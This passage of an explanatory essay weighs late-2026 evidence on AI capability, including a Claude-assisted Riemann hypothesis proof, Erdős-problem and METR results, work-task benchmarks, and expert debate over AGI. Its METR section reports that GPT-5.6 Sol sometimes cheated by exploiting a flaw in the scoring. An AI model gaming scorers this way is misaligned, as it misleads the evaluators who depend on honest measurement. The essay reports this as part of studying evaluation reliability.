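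The approach he describes builds on a method Stepanov used for a version of the hypothesis in a different number system. The method limits how many points can have some property by constructing a polynomial that is zero at all of them. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros. If it has a tenfold zero at each point, as (x − 3)¹⁰ does at 3, there can be at most 100 points. Repeated zeros give a much tighter limit, but finding them involves derivatives, which have no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude tried to get the same effect from a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. Claude suggested making the chain √X steps long for a sum over the numbers up to X.

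Alpöge's praise of Claude calls for some caution because he was describing his employer's product in the week of the company's stock market debut. But he also describes his own role as essential, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* agrees that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the model. The work took about six weeks, according to Business Today. Alpöge's timeline starts with an OpenAI announcement on 6 October about Stepanov determinants, so another company's model may also have contributed.

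For now, confidence in the proof comes from the computer checks. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that experts told Quanta Magazine the outline in Alpöge's note made no sense to them, and that Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered the mathematics around the argument. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Luke Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version of about 76,000 lines by 25 November, less than half a percent of the original length. The first version's length was therefore a poor guide to how much reasoning the theorem needs. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo is writing an explanation for mathematicians, but his 265-page draft of 22 November still had gaps.

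The Clay Mathematics Institute has not yet decided whether to award the prize, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

### Two of 68 open problems

A verified proof of an open problem is very strong evidence that a system can solve such a problem at least once, but it doesn't show how often the system fails. Companies choose which results to announce, and outsiders rarely know how many problems the companies tried. If a company gave a thousand open problems to a model that solves 1% of them, the model would solve about ten, and the announcement could look the same as one for a model that solved ten out of ten. Anthropic's report on the zeta result is more informative than most because it includes the 650 failed ideas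 and the failure to reach the original goal.

Epoch AI avoided this problem by choosing the questions in advance. It gave several models a fixed budget and the same set of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the others solved none.

Two out of 68 is about 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4% to 10%. The difference between two solutions and zero is too small to show that Astra is better. The problems may also be harder than most new research questions, since people had already tried and failed to solve them, and a larger budget might have produced more solutions. Still, 3% is probably a better guide than the Riemann proof to what will happen when someone picks an open problem and gives it to a model.

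Astra did far better on problems with known answers. In September it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of Epoch AI's FrontierMath. When that tier launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, on an earlier version of the set. Astra may have done better on these problems partly because whoever writes a benchmark problem has already made sure that known methods can solve it, which nobody can guarantee for an open problem.

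### How long a task a model can finish

METR's time horizon also counts failures. METR has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then tests a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. A simple form of the curve is:

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here P is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that people can rely on the model for a day's work. If h is eight hours and b is 1, the model completes 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

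In METR's figures from January 2026, the horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. It had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but about every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, and later estimates of the recent doubling time were about four months.

The test has since reached the limit of what it can measure. In the spring, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If a model completes nearly all the tasks, the results can't distinguish a horizon of 20 hours from one of 200.

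Cheating also makes the horizon hard to estimate. METR gave three values for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The horizon is longer if these runs count as successes than if they count as failures. Neither choice is obviously right, because a model that cheated might also have been able to do the task honestly. METR didn't consider these estimates robust.

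### Agents that do AI research

AI research, like mathematics, depends heavily on code, but a program can't check whether its conclusions are worth publishing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two not-yet-published research papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The papers' original authors could judge the agents' work with unusual expertise.

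The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may prefer their own approach. But the study separates the ability to run experiments from the ability to produce research that experts accept, which companies' figures often combine.

AI companies' figures for how much of their work AI does are self-reported and hard to compare. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it added to its software in May 2026. It also says that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February, based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined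 research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities.

The share of code a model writes is a weak measure of how much of the research it does. If a model writes four-fifths of the lines but people still spend most of their time deciding which experiments to run, research may go only a little faster. The rise from under 1% to 26% is stronger evidence, since Anthropic presumably used the same definition both times, but outsiders would need to rate a sample of the work themselves to confirm it.

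### Tests of paid work

Two 2025 tests comparing models with working professionals gave very different results. One, OpenAI's GDPval, covers 44 occupations. Experienced professionals supplied tasks from their own work, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then compared a model's version with an expert's without knowing which was which. At the launch in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for its own GPT-5.2 that December.

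The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, including product design, animation, architecture and data analysis. Evaluators compared each AI submission with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. At launch in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

These scores are too old to show what the models of late 2026 can do. ARC-AGI-3 scores, for example, rose from below 1% to 62.7% in six months. But the gap between scores on the two tests in the same autumn still needs an explanation.

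The kind of work explains much of the difference between the GDPval and freelance results. A GDPval task usually comes with clear instructions and the necessary files, and the result is often a document, spreadsheet or set of slides. The freelance projects took people about 29 hours on average, and many required video, sound or three-dimensional models. Thinking for longer doesn't help an agent fix a jerky animation or a mistimed voice-over if it can't see or hear the problem. A client also needs the whole project, so one unusable file can spoil an otherwise good submission.

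GDPval's results also depend on its scoring, which compares single pieces of work and counts a tie in the model's favour. A lawyer who prefers the model's brief half the time may still be unable to hand over the job, because someone has to check which briefs are good. Neither test includes much of what surrounds a task in a real job, such as asking a colleague what the client meant or remembering what went wrong last month.

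### Why mathematics is ahead

The mathematics results and the freelance results seem hard to reconcile. Understanding AI suggests that the intelligence needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond fields like mathematics and programming. Models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. There are several reasons to expect such a gap, and the most important is probably how easily the work can be checked.

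A model that fails on almost every attempt at a formal proof can still be useful, because Lean can check hundreds of attempts and find a correct one. In mathematics, pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, can therefore be close to the success rate the user gets. In most jobs, the first or second attempt has to be good. For example, no program can pick out the one wedding plan in 500 that the families will like, and nobody wants to read them all.

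Checking also helps during the work. Claude's subagents could test an idea against known zeros before building on it, and Lean checks that each line of a proof follows from the earlier ones. This keeps small errors from multiplying and ruining a long chain of reasoning. Checking also helps beforehand, in training, because companies can reward a model automatically on any number of problems. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) predicts similar advances wherever people can state a goal precisely and verify the result independently, such as in proving that critical software has no bugs.

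Mathematics also depends less on the abilities that models lack. Everything a mathematician needs to know about a problem can be written down, and much of it is in published papers. A proof doesn't depend on a customer's unspoken preferences, and it remains valid when circumstances change. The length of the work is also less of an obstacle, because even a lemma that took days to prove takes only a few lines to state. The next agent can use it without a record of how the last one found it.

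It is harder to say how much of the success comes from extended thinking. In the zeta work, Claude's first session produced many ideas but no progress, while the second went much deeper and succeeded, which suggests that more guesses alone were not enough. But the second session also had about 60 subagents, more numerical checks and the experience of the first, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of longer reasoning. That value is also hard to separate from other factors in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, which combined a stronger model with thousands of agents, and in Alpöge's work with Claude, which added a specialist's guidance.

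Researchers could make a fairer comparison on Epoch AI's 68 problems by giving one model the same total number of tokens in every test while varying the effort level (low or high), the number of agents (one or sixty), and access to Lean and Python. Astra solved only two of these problems, so researchers would also need easier ones, or the differences would be too small to measure.

According to Alpöge, Claude thought of the chain of √X theta lifts. Lean can confirm that the chain works, but only after someone has thought of it, so this is the best evidence from these cases that the models do more than search quickly through checkable steps. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents managed the part of the work that involved code they could run and test, but failed where the only check was the judgement of the researchers who knew the subject best.

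## What experts conclude and how they argue

AI researchers have seen much the same evidence but disagree about whether general intelligence is decades away, close or already here. Surveys show how far apart they are but not why. Their arguments are more informative about whether they disagree over what AI systems can do or over what "general intelligence" means.

### What two surveys asked

The most widely quoted survey comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. TechSpot reports that 76% of 475 AI researchers thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI. According to AAAI (2025), two-thirds of the respondents worked mainly in academia, 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on, and only 55% answered those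 on reasoning, for example, so the 76% may also come from fewer than 475 people.

The question is hard to apply to extended thinking because the first reasoning models came out while the panel behind the report was working, from summer 2024 to spring 2025. A researcher who saw reinforcement learning on long chains of thought as a new approach could have answered "very unlikely" and still expected AGI soon. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists weaknesses the report found in current systems, including long-term planning, causal reasoning, continual learning and memory for events. Models have become much better at planning since then, but extended thinking has not given them a lasting memory.

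The Forecasting Research Institute asks more precise questions. Its panel has over 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It asked how likely it was that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in which year that would happen. AGI here means a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

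- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will happen and, assuming it does, a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures gives only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050, though multiplying the medians of separate answers may not give the median of the combined forecast.

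This is a strict version of the economic definition. A system that outperformed nearly every lawyer, accountant and engineer would still fail it if good film editors were better than the system at editing films. Experts are also predicting what the panel will agree on, so an expert who thinks colleagues will be slow to accept the evidence should give a later date. Someone could therefore answer 2050 and still expect AI to change most office work long before then.

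### How the forecasts have aged

Several of the panel's short-term forecasts were too low. In the 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year, the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Claude Mythos.

The median expert predicted that the top score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon afterwards, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. That was about five years ahead of the forecast, but the section had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, two more than earlier models had solved between them.

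The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports a similar result from the institute's 2022 tournament. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. The forecasters overestimated progress on green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they weren't cautious about technology in general. Across all 38 questions with known outcomes, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

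Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close, though one was much too low. It also points out that people can expect AGI to arrive late for different reasons. Some expect slow progress on benchmarks, while others expect fast progress but think benchmarks are a poor guide to AGI. A surprisingly high benchmark score is evidence against the first view but not the second.

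The panel also estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The median forecast was about 20% by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Forecasts for 2040 varied widely, with 81% for the top quarter of experts and 30% for the bottom quarter (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

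The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis came much earlier than most of the panel expected, but the official answer for 2030 could still be "no", because a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution. The institute has accepted a solution to only one problem so far, and acceptance took seven years.

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works with the institute, gave a probability of 40% for 2030. The biggest influence on his forecast was a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in early 2025 that a solution might be a year and a half away. Hassabis was roughly right about the timing, though the results came from other companies. One accurate prediction is weak evidence that insiders forecast better, because AI executives make many predictions and people tend to remember the successful ones.

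### The case that general intelligence is already here

In February 2026, *Nature* published an argument that AI already has general intelligence. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, draw on philosophy, data science, AI and linguistics. Based on accounts by Johnson of the University of California San Diego and by Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, the argument goes roughly like this:

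- General intelligence requires breadth across many fields and enough depth in them, but not perfection or abilities beyond those of humans.
- People judge one another's intelligence by increasingly demanding evidence, and should judge machines in the same way.
- Leading language models hold adequate conversations, reach gold-medal level at olympiads and solve doctoral-level problems in several fields.
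- They therefore have general intelligence.

Revolutionary discoveries would be stronger evidence still, but the argument doesn't require them, because few people make any.

Chen and colleagues criticise definitions that require AI to do almost everything a human can do, because these don't specify which human. If the standard combines the best abilities of many experts, no individual person meets it. This is a good objection to using the forecasting panel's definition as a test of intelligence, since nobody outperforms most professionals in every occupation. It doesn't apply to the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues, which compares AI with a single well-educated adult. Such a person can remember last week's events, while GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories.

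*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the *Nature* article, objects that Chen and colleagues switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The switch can mislead because many readers take AGI to mean a system that can replace most workers, and conversation and exam results don't show that models can do this. Duraisamy mostly agrees with the article's argument but adds the word "jagged", because models match experts at some tasks and fail at others.

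Experts also disagree about whether generality depends on the level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman only at arithmetic, while early language models could attempt almost any request, though clumsily. For this reason, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that AGI arrived with language models, Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. He and Peter Norvig had made the case in 2023 in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, which compares these models to ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, though it was slow and unreliable.

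If they are right, extended thinking has made an already general system more capable, and even a large gain would not be a step toward generality. Joscha Bach, another AI researcher Musser interviewed, instead thinks a truly intelligent system would learn and reason better than people after reading far less than they do. By that standard, long chains of thought from a model trained on much of the internet are a sign of inefficiency.

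### Physical skill

After the Riemann announcement, Elon Musk said that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied in a post on 22 November 2026 (quoted in NDTV, 2026). He wrote that most 17-year-olds can learn to drive with 20 hours of practice, while companies with billions of hours of driving data still don't have level-5 cars, which could drive themselves anywhere a person can. He added that robots can't come close to what an eight-year-old can do without training, and concluded that this would be "a rather strange kind of superintelligence".

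Some users objected that robotaxis already carry passengers. Both claims can be true, because today's robotaxis operate only in certain areas and conditions. Another user pointed out that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. At 16 waking hours a day, that is about 100,000 hours, or one ten-thousandth of a billion. If LeCun's figure for the driving data is right, the teenager learns much more efficiently, even counting every waking hour since birth as training.

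But driving software and Claude are different systems, so the failures of one are little evidence about the other's reasoning. LeCun's argument is best understood as a reply to Musk's claim, because a superintelligence should be able to learn to drive, or at least design a system that can. The argument is weaker against claims of AGI that concern only mental work. None of the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues measure is a motor skill, and the forecasting panel's definition excludes physical tasks.

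The AAAI report gives a reason to count physical skill anyway. It argues that text leaves out the everyday knowledge that people take for granted, and that an agent can get this knowledge only by interacting with the world. Of the respondents who answered its questions on embodiment, 75% thought it was important for the future of AI research. But only 31% of respondents answered those questions, and people already interested in robots were probably more likely to do so.

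### What a test score measures

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argues in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that researchers lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition. She also argues that AI is an "alien intelligence" that doesn't work the way people do, and recommends adapting the methods psychologists use with babies and animals.

One of her examples is Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst discovered that Hans was reacting to small movements his questioners made without noticing, and that Hans failed when they didn't know the answer. His correct answers therefore weren't evidence that he could do arithmetic.

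A language model could similarly score well by recognising familiar wording. Controls like the renamed Blocks World problems can reveal this. Mitchell's concern applies less to new theorems, because there was no existing proof whose wording the model could recognise.

Mitchell's 2021 paper *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* also calls it a fallacy to assume that intelligence is all in the brain, since human thinking may depend on the body, emotions and other people. If she is right, a list of separately scored mental abilities describes human intelligence incompletely. But machines may not need a body, emotions or other people to think, and the mathematical results suggest that they can do without them in at least one field.

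### Reliability and learning on the job

Gary Marcus has long argued that reliability matters more than impressive results, because people can't safely give general responsibility to a system that fails unpredictably on ordinary problems. The mathematics results don't refute this, since a low success rate is acceptable where a computer can check the proofs. His argument is strongest for work where checking an answer takes as long as producing it.

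Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He said that models lacked continual learning, since a user can't tell them something and expect them to remember it. He also criticised the kind of training that produces extended thinking, because it judges every step by a single reward at the end. Results published since then, in 2026, are strong evidence that this training works better than his criticism might suggest, but they provide little evidence about continual learning.

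Hassabis has also named continual learning as a missing part, along with consistency. In 2025 he pointed out that models that could win Olympiad gold still made mistakes in school mathematics. Researchers can test claims like these directly. For example, they could give a model a new job for a month, let no one add to its instructions, and see whether it makes fewer mistakes in the last week than in the first.

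### One fact, three definitions

Suppose that everyone agrees on one fact. A version of Claude, working with a specialist for about six weeks, produced a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The three definitions still give it different weight:

| Meaning of general intelligence | What the proof adds | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The breadth of a well-educated adult | Almost nothing, since GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics | Whether the model can also remember, see and hear as well as that adult |
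| Efficient learning of new skills | Some evidence, since there was no known proof to copy | How much similar mathematics the model had practised, and which ideas Alpöge supplied |
| Outperforming people at most paid work | Strong evidence about part of one small profession | How well the model does other jobs, and how much supervision it needs |

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, applies a similar method to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The paper groups definitions by what they count as an achievement. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, it reaches these verdicts:

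- By task performance, the claim can hold if the chosen tasks are broad enough.
- By economic effect, the answer is unclear without evidence that AI can replace a wide range of workers.
- On Google DeepMind's scale of levels, the systems are "Emerging", below "Competent".
- By profile of mental abilities, the claim fails, largely because of memory.
- By efficiency in learning new skills, it fails because of low ARC-AGI-2 scores.

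The paper also considers the view that no single definition is possible or desirable, which gives no verdict. It mainly finds that the claim sounds stronger than it is, because the claim mentions a well-educated adult but compares the system with that adult only on selected tasks, not the full range of abilities.

One person chose the definitions and applied them, so others might reach different verdicts. The verdict on learning new skills was already weak, because it relied on the score of a small model that had won a contest, even though leading models had scored higher. Claude Opus 5 has since reached 90.4%. That doesn't prove it learns efficiently, but low scores are no longer a reason to deny that it does.

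Aguilera Briones argues that better capabilities alone won't end the dispute, which is true of some disagreements but not all. One test is whether the two sides would predict different results from the same experiment. Chen and Hendrycks could predict the same score on a memory test and still disagree about how much it matters, so their disagreement is mainly about the definition. Karpathy and someone who expects AGI within two years would probably predict different results from the month-long job, so they disagree at least partly about facts.

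### Two common inferences

Musk's conclusion assumes that a system able to solve one of the hardest human problems can also do easier things. This is usually a safe assumption about people, who learn everyday skills first, so anyone who proves a famous theorem can almost certainly follow a film. Machines don't have to develop in that order. Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is that things that are hard for people may be easy for computers, and the reverse. When Mayland made his forecast, he kept in mind that a problem that seems extremely hard to people might be easier for AI.

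Success at a task shows that a system has the abilities the task requires. The Riemann proof is therefore good evidence that Claude, with some guidance, can develop a long and original argument. It is not evidence of lasting memory, because saved files can carry results from one session to the next.

One missing ability doesn't show that a system can't reason. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events, but he still scored above average on an intelligence test. Occasional errors don't rule out reasoning either. In the AAAI survey, only 37.4% of those who answered the question said a process must guarantee correct results to count as reasoning. A failure is more informative when it involves the ability in question, as when a model makes illegal moves in the Tower of Hanoi even though its prompt contains the method for solving it.

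Molaison's case also shows why critics care about missing abilities. He could reason about a problem in front of him, but he needed other people's care for the rest of his life. A model without lasting memory may likewise reason well and still be unable to do a job that requires remembering what happened last week.
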